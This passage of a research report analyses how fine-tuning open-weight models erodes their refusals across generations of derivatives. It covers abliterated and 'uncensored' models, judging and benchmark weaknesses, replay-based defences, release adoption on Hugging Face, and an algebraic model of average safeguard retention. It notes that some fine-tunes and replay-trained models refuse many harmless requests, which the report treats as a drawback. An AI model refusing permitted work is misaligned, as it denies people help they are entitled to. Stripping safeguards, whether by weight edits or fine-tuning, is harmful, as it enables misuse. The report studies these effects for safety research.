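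One of the remaining five is the Abliterated model, whose maker set out to remove its refusals. The other four are ordinary fine-tunes, which lost 0.6 points on average, ranging from 5.7 points worse to 6.2 points better. Four models are too few to give a general rate, but these results don't suggest that ordinary fine-tuning of this release routinely removes its safeguards. For these small models, starting from the pretrained version seems to reduce safety far more than fine-tuning the instruct version does.

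The four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives scored 0.7 points better than their parent on average, but individual results varied widely. Sushi-Coder, trained for competitive programming, scored 13.5 points worse. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, trained to call software tools, scored 18.5 points better, but it also scored 30 points worse on harmless requests because it had become more likely to refuse almost any request.

Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models. The Llama-3.1-8B group scored 1.4 points better than its parent on misuse, and the Qwen3.5-27B group scored 2.3 points worse. The largest loss in either group, 13.3 points, came from LeetCoder, another model trained on programming problems. None of the models deliberately altered to stop refusing lost even half as much.

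### Why an uncensored model can look safe

The Abliterated model lost only 1.9 points, although its maker had edited the weights to remove the internal signal that triggers refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model with "Uncensored" in its name scored 3.8 points better than Meta's original. Either these modifications failed or the tests missed their effect.

The modification of the smaller model seems to have failed. The model refused a test prompt asking for a message encouraging drug use. Han and Takahashi also compared the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in each model, and found it essentially unchanged in this one. A successful edit should have changed it, unless the edit acted only on layers later than the one they examined. The Uncensored model did write the message, so in its case the problem is more likely to be the tests than a failed modification.

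Part of the problem may be that every model received the same system prompt, a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also raises the scores of any model that follows instructions, and someone who downloads an uncensored model is unlikely to add such a prompt. The range of scores is also narrow. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct itself scored only 55.8 on misuse and the pretrained model 38.3, so all of Meta's safety training added 17.5 points on this test. A loss of 5.7 points is about a third of that.

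The judging is a more serious weakness. Three language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, labelled every reply, and the majority decided. Han and Takahashi report that all three agreed on 22.4% of about 276,000 replies from models fitted with the safety add-on. The judges chose between two labels, such as "refusal" or "accept", so random labelling would have produced full agreement 25% of the time. Agreement was better on multiple-choice questions and on some of the misuse prompts, but the overall figure is a reason to put little weight on differences of a few points.

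The choice of judge also affects the add-on's main result, an average gain of 8.5 points for the Llama-3.2-1B relatives. When each judge's labels were used alone on the same replies, from a slightly smaller set of models, Qwen's gave a gain of 12.1 points, while Llama's and Gemma's each gave a loss of 0.1. The researchers treat the sizes of their results as indicative only, which seems right.

### Broken replies, and other ways to mismeasure safety

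Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to give a sensible reply to a safety question. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, some models answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, and the unsafe rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. A single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request, so much of this apparent loss of safety was a loss of coherence.

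In a starker case from Han and Takahashi's audit, a pruned and retrained coding version of Qwen3.5-27B answered the drug prompt with a long string of punctuation marks and digits, and the majority label was that the attack had succeeded.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on harmful data scored 3.3 points safer than its parent on misuse, while its general ability score fell from 36.5 to about 5. A model that can hardly answer anything may seem safe because its harmful answers are also poor. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of replies alongside their safety, which would expose both errors.

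Even when the text is coherent, the result can depend on the questions. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its parent on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The result can also depend on what counts as a failure. In the same study, as Llama-3.2-1B trained on general instructions, it gave a smaller share of unsafe replies but complied with a larger share of requests. Some replies go along with a harmful request without containing anything dangerous, so a study that counts refusals and one that counts harmful content may reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

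Absolute scores are therefore almost useless for comparing one study with another. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to 9.4% of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' questions, but the equivalent figure in Han and Takahashi's audit was about 44%, averaged across benchmarks that include jailbreaks and other tricks. Only differences within a study mean much, and small ones may be due to chance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one sequence of fine-tuning three times, changing only the random seed, and the final Llama model's harmful-answer rate averaged 41.0% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Variation of that size would obscure several of the losses in the table above. Test settings add further variation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite Fraser and colleagues (2025), who found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, substantially altered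 the safety scores.

Measuring changes inside the model doesn't avoid these problems. Han and Takahashi found only a weak link between how far a model's refusal direction had moved and how much worse the model performed across their four areas. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning made models less safe and fine-tuning with added refusal examples made them much safer, yet both rotated the refusal direction well away from its original position.

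### What second and third rounds add

*Unforgotten Safety* doesn't test whether repeated rounds add up, because each of its models was trained on only one task after its safety training. The best evidence comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct first on code, then on German news summaries, and then on science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and no safety data. After every round, they gave the model 240 harmful requests and counted the harmful answers.

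They ran all six possible orders of the tasks, so each task comes first, second and third equally often. Averaging over the orders compares the rounds without favouring any task. The first two rows below show the percentage of harmful requests that did *not* get a harmful answer, averaged over the orders. The third row gives a broader safety score from Guo and colleagues. Higher is safer in every row.

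| Model and study | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 94.2 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 47.9 | 35.7 | 29.2 | 31.3 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Guo and colleagues | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |

In the first two rows, the loss shrank with each round. Llama lost 18% of its remaining safety in the first round, 9% in the second and 5% in the third. Mistral lost 25% in the first round and 18% in the second, then regained a little in the third. The loss per generation, δ, was therefore not constant for either model.

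The averages also hide increases and decreases in individual rounds. Every first round increased harmful answers, but of the 24 second and third rounds, 14 increased them, eight reduced them and two left them unchanged. A few of those changes were only two or three requests out of 240, but others were large. No sequence brought a model back to its original level of harmful answers.

The last task mattered more than it would if the effects of each round simply added up. Training on science questions took Llama's harmful-answer rate to 10.4% when it came first, but sequences that ended with science questions finished at 47.7% on average. Training on code showed the opposite pattern, raising harmful answers in both models when it came first and reducing them in all four sequences where it came last. The models may have recovered some of their tendency to refuse, or they may have started giving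 code-like replies that the judge considered harmless. Either way, two models can differ widely in safety after the same number of fine-tuning rounds because of what they were trained on last.

A smaller experiment in the same study nearly isolates the effect of the number of rounds. The researchers split 5,000 code examples into three batches and trained on them one after another, using the same total number of training steps as a single round on all 5,000. For Llama, the split made little difference, with a harmful-answer rate of 28.7% after three rounds and 30.4% after one. For Mistral, the rate was 69.6% after three rounds and 59.2% after one, so splitting the training did more damage. With one run per model, this is only weak evidence that the number of rounds can matter apart from the amount of training.

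Some releases also lose much less safety than others. Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT was fine-tuned on the same three tasks in all six orders, and its harmful-answer rate rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. It lost about 2% of its remaining safety per round.

Guo and colleagues found that safety declined more steadily. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, legal reasoning and code, and later added finance and science. Each round removed between 14% and 29% of the remaining safety score, and a constant loss of 23% per round would have produced the same final score. The order of the first three tasks made little difference, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three rounds. The experiment covers more rounds than any other, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds.

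Its weakness is the score, which averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias. A total loss of refusal, with the other two unchanged, could have lowered the score by at most 33 points, from 91.4 to about 58, but it fell to 43.6 after three rounds and 24.9 after five. Truthfulness or bias must therefore have got much worse too, and the scores published for each round do not separate them from refusal. A general loss of competence could produce the same curve.

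For refusal, the evidence better supports a loss that levels off over repeated rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured harmful answers directly and balanced the order of the tasks, and both of their main models lost the most safety in the first round. On their figures, the step from a release to its child removes two to three times as much safety as the step from child to grandchild. Most recorded fine-tunes are direct children, and many of the rest probably descend from an official instruct model one step down, so most of the unintended loss in the population should come from first steps. Later rounds still matter somewhat, particularly for a model like Mistral, which lost nearly a fifth of its remaining safety in the second round.

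However, we can't infer much about a line of ten rounds from three. These chains are also more uniform than real ones, because the same team trained every generation with the same settings. On the hub, each developer chooses a parent model, and may pick a particular fine-tune because it refuses less, or add safety examples that its maker left out. None of these experiments measured how refusal changed along an actual line of published models.

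### Fine-tuning without the loss

Several methods preserve a model's safeguards during fine-tuning, at least in the laboratory. The simplest, called replay, is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Alssum and colleagues used a version in which the model also has to reproduce its original output scores on those examples. With 250 of them alongside 5,000 maths problems, the harmful-answer rate was 0.5% instead of 66.0%. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the rate was 2.3%, and with only 50 safety examples it was 3.5%.

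Replay also works over several rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to each round, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless requests that look suspicious. When the models trained on these examples and also had to stay close to their original outputs, Llama finished three rounds with a harmful-answer rate of 1.1%. Mistral finished at 7.4%, compared with 52.1% before any fine-tuning, so descendants can be safer than the release they came from.

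Guo and colleagues built a more elaborate method, also called SafeAnchor. It finds the directions of weight change that most affect safe behaviour and largely prevents training from moving the weights along them. After each round, it tests the model and runs brief safety training if refusals have dropped by more than 5%. Their Llama model still scored 85.2 after three rounds and 81.6 after five, a loss of about two points per round. When a tenth of the training data was safety examples instead, the model scored 64.8 after three rounds, which was better than the 43.6 from ordinary fine-tuning but far from full protection.

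The main drawback of replay is needless refusal. After three rounds with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's combined method, Mistral refused 61.5% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 13.0% originally. When it was trained only to match its original outputs, and not on the supplied answers, it refused about 18%, but it also kept most of its original tendency to answer harmful requests.

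Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, reduces refusals of those harmless requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally refused 72.4% of them, but only 12.3% after three rounds without any safety data. A developer who finds the official model too cautious may see this drop as an improvement, and would have little reason to add safety examples that prevent it.

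## How quickly new releases replace old ones as starting points

If the first fine-tune causes most of the unintended damage, the safety of a new derivative depends heavily on which release its developer started from. Developers seem to move to newer releases faster or slower depending on what we count.

Take Meta's Llama models. On OpenRouter, a service that runs models on its customers' behalf, Llama's share of the text that open models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Meta's share of newly published derivatives also fell, but it was still 11% in February 2026. And in May 2026 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by then almost two years old, had more downloads than any other model of its size. All of these figures come from Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, which tracks about 1,500 language models. (OpenRouter supplied only its top ten open models for each month,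 so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list.)

The flow of new derivatives shows which models developers are starting from now. It differs from current downloads, which give a rough idea of which models people are fetching to run, and from the stock, which is every model still available, used or not.

### Where new derivatives come from

Lambert and Brand identify derivatives from the parent tags on Hugging Face. They count a model only if its parent is on their list of prominent models and it has had more than five downloads, and they leave out copies repackaged for home computers. These filters remove many abandoned experiments and compressed copies, but probably also most derivatives of derivatives, because a hobbyist's fine-tune is unlikely to be on that list, so models built on it aren't counted. The resulting figures are therefore mostly shares of direct derivatives, and can't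 be used to estimate how common direct derivatives are.

The leading source of base models changed twice in a little over two years. Models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's were the base for 44% in August 2024. The share built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then, Meta's share had fallen to 11% and the combined share of all European laboratories to 4%. Mistral lost its lead even though it kept publishing models.

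DeepSeek shows that a celebrated release can change what people use without becoming a common starting point. In January 2026, its models processed 31% of the open-model text on OpenRouter. Yet of the 70% of new derivatives that were based on Chinese laboratories' models in February, only about one percentage point came from laboratories other than Qwen, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek's best-known models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and few hobbyists can afford to fine-tune one.

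These shares are by laboratory, so they don't show which model versions people used. Alibaba published Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Someone who fine-tuned Qwen2.5 in February 2026 counts towards Qwen's 69% just as much as someone who fine-tuned Qwen3.5. Every Qwen user could also move to a new version without changing Qwen's share. Switching to another laboratory's model doesn't necessarily improve safety either. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gave five times as many unsafe replies as the larger Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning.

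Ideally, we would know the age of the release behind each new derivative. The hub's records contain the necessary dates, but nobody seems to have published the distribution. Lambert and Brand's figures give a rough lower limit on the share built on older releases. The last Llama release they mention came out in April 2025, so nearly all of Meta's 11% of new derivatives in February 2026 must have started from models at least ten months old. Google's Gemma models also held about 10% over the previous year with few new releases, the main one being Gemma 3 in March 2025. Llama and Gemma together make up about a fifth of new derivatives. Some of Qwen's share also comes from older releases, because Qwen3.5 had only just appeared and many developers were presumably still using Qwen3 or Qwen2.5.

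Hugging Face's figures suggest that new Qwen derivatives appear at a steady rate, with no obvious burst at each launch. Its summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day throughout the first seven months of the year. Hugging Face takes this as a sign that Qwen has become a default choice for developers, whether or not there has been a recent launch.

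The rate seems to have held since then. Hugging Face's fall report puts the total above 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If that count dates from the end of October, the rate is about 200 a day or slightly more. Between the two counts, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest start of any model on Hugging Face. Despite the launch's popularity, there is no visible wave of new derivatives in the totals. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether developers who would have fine-tuned an older Qwen model switched to the new one.

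The totals also depend on what counts as a derivative. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. By August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026).

Some developers adopt new releases quickly. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed two compressed copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 among its trending models, one of them with its refusals removed. Judging by its name, the original was less than two weeks old. But the list also included a newly updated coding model built on Qwen3.5-4B, which dates from February. Trending lists skew towards new models, so even one entry with an older parent is notable.

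### How long a release keeps attracting fine-tunes

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to describe this with a formula that other researchers had devised for citations of scientific papers. A new paper typically gathers citations quickly and then more slowly as the field moves on, and they expected fine-tunes of a release to behave similarly. Their formula gives the total number of fine-tunes *t* months after a release:

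c(t) = exp[λ · Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)] − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Immediacy, μ, sets when adoption takes off, and a larger value means a later start. Longevity, σ, sets how spread out adoption is over time. Relative fitness, λ, sets the eventual total, because the formula approaches e^λ − 1 as Φ approaches 1.

For OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022, the fitted values are λ = 9.2155, σ = 1.4702 and μ practically zero. After one month, ln *t* is 0 and Φ is one half, so the formula gives e^4.608 − 1, or about 99 fine-tunes. The same calculation for later months gives this curve:

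| Months after release | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on the fitted curve | 99 | 1,235 | 3,600 | 6,600 | 8,700 | 10,050 |

The number of OPT-125M fine-tunes grows fastest in the fourth and fifth months, by about 800 a month. About a third of the eventual total arrives after the first year, and an eighth after the second. Community engagement is much shorter-lived, lasting about six weeks on average by Choksi and colleagues' count. If OPT-125M is at all typical, people keep fine-tuning a release long after they stop discussing it.

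The formula works badly for many of the most important models. It failed to fit ten of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, including all the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models in that group and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All ten came out in 2024, so they were among the newest starting points at the time. For others, the formula fits the early months but gives implausible long-run totals. The values for Llama-2-7b-hf imply about 4.5 million eventual fine-tunes, more than the total number of models of all kinds on the hub in October 2026.

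Bhandari and colleagues also applied the formula to downloads, predicting from 20 days of data that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand put its lifetime total at 24.8 million in May 2026, more than a year later. The formula is useful for describing how a completed adoption curve rose and flattened, but I would not use it to forecast when developers will leave a release.

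A simpler result from the same data is more reliable. Of the 4,121 models that Bhandari and colleagues analysed for fine-tuning, 52 (1.26%) accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. The count leaves out early models such as BERT and GPT-2. Most releases therefore have almost no effect on what derivatives inherit. A refresh depends on a few dozen heavily used models, and the 50 with the most fine-tunes included several generations at once, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2.

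This concentration could help or hurt safety. If developers move from one widely used release to a safer one, a large share of new derivative models becomes safer at once. If the most popular release has weak safeguards, or stays popular for years, better-protected releases from other laboratories will have little effect.

### Why download rankings look so old

In Lambert and Brand's tables of the most downloaded models, taken on 23 May 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led the models with seven to nine billion parameters. It had 152.4 million downloads, ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 133.8 million. Llama-2-7b-hf, from July 2023, was ninth with 31.2 million. The newest model in the top ten, Qwen3-8B, was about 13 months old. At first, these tables look like strong evidence against a refresh.

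But these are lifetime totals, which favour models that have been available for longer. Qwen3.5-4B had one of the more successful launches of early 2026, with 6.3 million downloads in its first 60 days, 3.9 million of them in the second month. At that pace, it would need another eight or nine months to reach the 39.4 million downloads of the tenth-ranked model with one to five billion parameters. A ranking by lifetime downloads can therefore lag behind a real change in what people download by most of a year.

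Lambert and Brand correct for age by comparing each model's downloads with a benchmark, the tenth-highest total among similar-sized models at the same number of days after release. Qwen3.5-4B had four times its benchmark at 60 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b kept its early popularity, with 19 times its benchmark after a week and 20 times after 180 days. MiniMax M2.1 fell from four times its benchmark after a week to below it after 90 days. New releases can gain users faster than most older ones did, but some are fading after three months.

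The download rankings also include more recent releases among very large models. Three of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5-FP8 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, had come out in the previous few months. But hobbyists are least able to fine-tune models of this size. Models under ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and older models stay popular longer in that group.

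Downloads within a fixed period are better evidence of current use. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, most of them about ten months old, had 32.9 million downloads in total, roughly as many as OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Much older models seem to persist as well, judging by Meta's downloads. Fortune, citing Hugging Face, reports 227 million downloads of Meta's models in 2026 up to mid-August, or about 30 million a month. Lambert and Brand count 476 million for Llama from November 2023 to March 2026, or about 17 million a month. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since Fortune's covers everything Meta has published and Lambert and Brand filtered out unexplained spikes. Even so, downloads of Meta's models don't seem to have collapsed as Llama disappeared from OpenRouter's top ten.

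According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face's summer report found that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and that 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. Only one of those models was also among the 25 most liked, so the releases that attract attention are rarely the ones that people download most.

The hub gives 2 March 2022 as the creation date of every repository created before then, so some 2022 dates are wrong. Bhandari and colleagues therefore excluded BERT and GPT-2, which came out years earlier. Some of the 13 models are probably also older than their recorded dates, which would make the top of the ranking even older than it appears.

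Much of that ranking is irrelevant to safeguards, though. The report's example of a heavily used old model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Friedman also ranked it first in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, with 9.1% of all downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The model turns sentences into lists of numbers so software can search and compare them. It can't answer a harmful request, so it has no refusals to lose. Lambert and Brand leave such models out, which makes their tables a better guide here despite the problem of lifetime totals.

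A download doesn't always mean that a person chose a model. Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests and bots repeatedly download the same small models. Once a developer has written a model's name into a script, the script can keep downloading that model for years. But a company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and run it for millions of customers. Downloads could therefore overstate or understate the use of old models.

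Below the very top, the rankings change more. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,000 most downloaded models in four snapshots between June 2022 and April 2024. About half the list changed from each snapshot to the next, and 2,535 different models appeared in total. For NPM, the main registry of JavaScript packages, the total was only 1,127. Some models that entered the Hugging Face list were returning after dropping out, so not every change was a new model replacing an old one. The snapshots also came from separately compiled datasets, and differences in coverage may explain part of the turnover. The study is now old for this field, but the difference between Hugging Face and NPM is large enough to hold despite some error.

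### Shorter lives in scientific papers

Researchers who use language models in their work also seem to be moving on from each model sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 open and closed models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Trišović used a language model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the paper had used the cited model or only mentioned it. Trišović then fitted a curve to each model's yearly number of users and defined the model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half the peak.

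Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. Compounded over three years, those rates would cut the time to peak by about 61% and the lifespan by about 54%. On average, models released in 2019 peaked after four years, and those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half. Release year predicted time to peak and lifespan better than a model's size, architecture or openness did.

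The figures for recent models rest on very little data. Trišović's counts stop at the end of 2025, so a model released in 2023 has only three yearly totals, the minimum needed to define the parabola the method fits to each model. A parabola also falls as steeply as it rises, so a model whose counts rise quickly will automatically appear to have a short life. Excluding models with short records reduced the effect only modestly, which suggests that the trend is real even if the percentages are uncertain.

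The study also tracks the use of models in papers, not the creation of derivatives. Papers appear months after the work they describe, and a scientist who classifies documents with an unmodified model creates no derivative. The study does support the general idea behind a refresh, that newer models displace older ones and do so sooner than they used to. But the displacement it finds is slow compared with how quickly attention shifts on Hugging Face. Even for the 2023 models, use was still growing more than a year after release.

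### The models that remain available

According to the AI Wire, the number of models on the hub rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, and Hugging Face's counter stood at 3,192,960 in late October. That is a net increase of roughly 2,500 models a day. Deleting as many models as the hub held in October would take 11 years at the rate Rahman and colleagues saw in mid-2025.

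Even if every newly added model started from a new release, the population as a whole would therefore change slowly. Ignoring deletions, models added since January made up only about 18% of the total at the end of July 2026. The rest were older models, including uncensored copies.

Most of this stock matters little in practice because few people download it. The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The stock matters more for people deliberately looking for a less restricted model. They can still download an unpopular one, which limits the effect of a refresh.

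Of the three quantities, new releases refresh only the flow of new derivatives, and only partly. Developers' favourite laboratory has changed twice since 2023, but in February 2026 at least a fifth of new derivatives probably still came from releases about ten months old or older. The true share could be much higher, because we don't know which Qwen versions developers were using. Current downloads change more slowly, especially among the small models that people most often run and modify. New releases add to the stock without replacing what is already there.

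## A simple model of average safety from depth, loss and replacement

The figures for depth, loss and adoption come from different studies, and nobody seems to have combined them to estimate how safe the average derivative is. The algebraic model below, which is this report's own illustration, does so roughly. It leaves out a great deal, but it shows when long lines of descent would matter.

### Building the model

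Suppose developers publish derivatives one at a time. Each developer starts from a base-model release with probability *m*, and otherwise from an existing derivative chosen at random. Either way, the new model keeps a fraction 1 − δ of its parent's safeguards. For now, every base-model release is equally safe, with safeguards set to 100%.

A derivative is at depth one if its developer started from a release, which has probability *m*. To produce a model at depth two, the developer must pick a derivative (probability 1 − *m*) that is itself at depth one (probability *m*). Each further level multiplies the probability by 1 − *m* again. Once the mix of depths has settled, the probability of depth *k* is therefore m(1 − m)^(k−1). A model at depth *k* keeps (1 − δ)^k of the release's safeguards. Multiplying these two expressions and adding up over all depths gives:

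average share kept = m(1 − δ) / [1 − (1 − m)(1 − δ)]

Suppose each step removes a tenth of the remaining safeguards, so δ is 0.1. With *m* at 0.79, close to its value in the recorded fine-tuning trees, the average derivative keeps 88% of the original safeguards. If every derivative came directly from a release, the average would be 90%. The table includes two other rates of loss. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Gemma lost about 2% per round and Mistral lost 25% in its first round.

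| Direct-start share, *m* | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.79 | 97% | 88% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 64% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 31% | 13% |

In the row for 0.79, with δ at 0.1, the first step accounts for ten of the twelve points lost, and all later generations account for the other two. If *m* is instead 0.55, the share of language models that Horwitz and colleagues found one step from the root, the average falls only to 83%. Depth becomes the larger problem when *m* is not much bigger than δ. The average derivative loses half its safeguards when *m* equals δ/(1 − δ), which is 0.11 in this example.

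Toh and Jain argue that drift widens with each generation, and the model gives the same result along any single line of descent: 90% of the original safety remains after one step, 81% after two and 73% after three. But the population average stops falling because people keep adding new direct derivatives, which retain 90%. The average would fall towards zero only if nobody ever started from a release again.

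Even the bad cases take a long time to develop. The first derivative in a family has only the base model to copy, so the early members are shallow. With *m* at 0.05, a family would still keep about 54% on average after a thousand derivatives and 39% after a million, which is more derivatives than Wei and colleagues found on the whole hub. The average would eventually settle at the 31% in the table.

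### Gradual loss and total loss

The formula also applies when damage is all-or-nothing. Suppose a derivation step usually does no harm, but has probability δ of destroying the safeguards completely. A model at depth *k* is then intact only if all *k* steps were harmless, which has probability (1 − δ)^k. The same sum now gives the share of models still intact, which is again 88% when *m* is 0.79 and δ is 0.1.

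An unsafe model is much easier to find in the population with all-or-nothing losses, where about 123 of 1,000 derivatives would have no safeguards. Among 1,000 derivatives with gradual losses, the deepest would probably be about five steps down and would still have 59% of its safeguards. Both populations average 88%, so a regulator can't use the average to judge how easily someone could find a model that refuses nothing.

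### Releases of unequal safety

Real releases differ in safety, so the 100% needs to be replaced with a starting level, which is the average safety of the releases weighted by how many derivatives descend from each. The population's average safety is roughly the starting level multiplied by the share kept.

Suppose every existing derivative descends from a release that scores 60 out of 100, and a laboratory publishes one that scores 90. From then on, 30% of direct starts use the new release and the rest use the old one, while developers who build on derivatives still pick at random. With *m* at 0.79, about 13% of derivatives descend from the new release by the time the population has doubled, and the starting level has risen from 60 to 64. After the population doubles again, the level is 66, and it cannot pass 69 unless more developers switch.

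A complete switch would help much more, but gradually, because a better release improves the population only as fast as developers adopt it. If every direct start used the new release, the starting level would reach 73 when the population had doubled. At its 2026 growth rate, the hub as a whole would take about three and a half years to double.

The average should also include pretrained models, which are releases with few safeguards. Han and Takahashi found a 17.5-point gap between the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. With a gap of that size, the starting level would fall by 3.5 points if one developer in five began from the pretrained model.

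### Immigration, and a ratchet that slips

Population geneticists use nearly the same equation for migration from a mainland to an island. The island's animals breed among themselves, but each generation some newcomers arrive from a mainland population that never changes. These newcomers keep pulling the island population back towards the mainland one, however far it diverges. In the safety model, the release corresponds to the mainland population and its direct derivatives to the newcomers.

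Let S be the average share of safeguards that existing derivatives keep. A new derivative then keeps, on average, (1 − δ)[m + (1 − m)S]. The first term in the brackets comes from direct starts and the second from building on derivatives. The average stops changing when this share equals S, and solving for S gives the formula above.

The accumulation view also has a biological counterpart in Muller's ratchet, the build-up of harmful mutations in a population that reproduces without sex. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* (Metzger and Eule, 2013) describes the mechanism. Individuals differ in how many harmful mutations they carry, and in a finite population, the group with the fewest can die out by chance. Reverse mutations are too rare to restore that group, so its loss, called a click of the ratchet, leaves the fittest remaining individuals with more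 harmful mutations than the fittest had before. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can undo a click by combining the undamaged parts of two damaged genomes.

A line of fine-tunes has no such mixing, but the ratchet also depends on the least damaged individuals dying out, and copying a release doesn't remove it. As long as developers can still download the original, they can start again from it. Losses of refusal are also easier to reverse than mutations. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, a third of the second and third rounds of fine-tuning reduced harmful answers, though the training data was unrelated to safety.

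Merging is the nearest thing to recombination, but Laufer and colleagues found it much rarer than other ways of making a derivative. It also isn't a dependable repair. Gilestro ran three lines of language models for six generations, teaching each line one new skill per generation. Final accuracy across all six skills was 0.80 for lines that never merged, 0.66 when models merged with their own line's ancestor from three generations back, and 0.27 when every model had to merge with a contemporary from another line. Gilestro compares the stored ancestor to a seed bank from which a plant population can renew itself. An old release still on the hub could play a similar part, although the experiment measured skills, not refusal.

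### Why Gilestro counts samples and not shares

Gilestro applies immigration mainly to model collapse, the gradual loss of rare knowledge when each model learns from the output of the one before. In the simplest version, a model's knowledge is a list of items, each with a probability. The next model is trained on *n* items drawn at random from its parent, and its probabilities match the frequencies in that sample. A rare item may not appear in the sample, in which case it is lost. Diversity, the chance that two randomly drawn items differ, shrinks by a fraction 1/*n* each generation.

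Adding *r* verified real examples from a fixed source to each generation's training data keeps diversity from falling to zero. If *r* is much smaller than *n*, diversity settles at about 2r/(2r + 1) of the source's diversity. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of it, and ten preserve 95%.

Surprisingly, *n* has dropped out. Ten real examples work as well among two million copied ones as among two hundred. In a larger training set, the real examples make up a smaller share, roughly r/n, but the random loss they have to offset, 1/n, shrinks by the same factor, so the balance between the two depends only on *r*.

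Conservation biologists have long used a version of this result, the rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from drifting away from its neighbours. *The evolutionary ecology of molecular replicators* extends the rule to replicators in general and notes that much of the later research is about when it fails. The rule applies only to average gene frequencies at equilibrium. *Allelic Richness following Population Founding Events* points out that it was never meant to predict whether a particular variant is present.

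Gilestro finds the same limit for rare knowledge. An item that appears in one real example in ten thousand needs about ten thousand real examples per generation, and even then has only a 63% chance of appearing in any given generation. The examples must also cover the right subject. When Gilestro used a fixed number of real examples on one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same number was spread across all ten.

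Ten fresh starts can't protect an unlimited number of derivatives. Gilestro's learners are retrained on their parents' output, whereas a fine-tune begins with a complete copy of its parent's weights. Its loss comes from the training that follows, and that loss doesn't shrink as the population grows. In the model here, average safety therefore depends on the share of direct starts rather than their number. Ten direct starts in every thousand derivatives make *m* equal to 0.01, and with δ at 0.1 the average derivative would keep only 8% of its safeguards.

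The six-generation experiment is closer to what happens on the hub, because each model continued training its parent's adapter. Every generation trained on 300 new examples and 150 from earlier skills. In the lines that never merged, the first skill didn't erode at all. This fits the evidence that replaying safety examples preserves refusal, so δ can be close to zero if developers replay them.

### If developers don't choose parents at random

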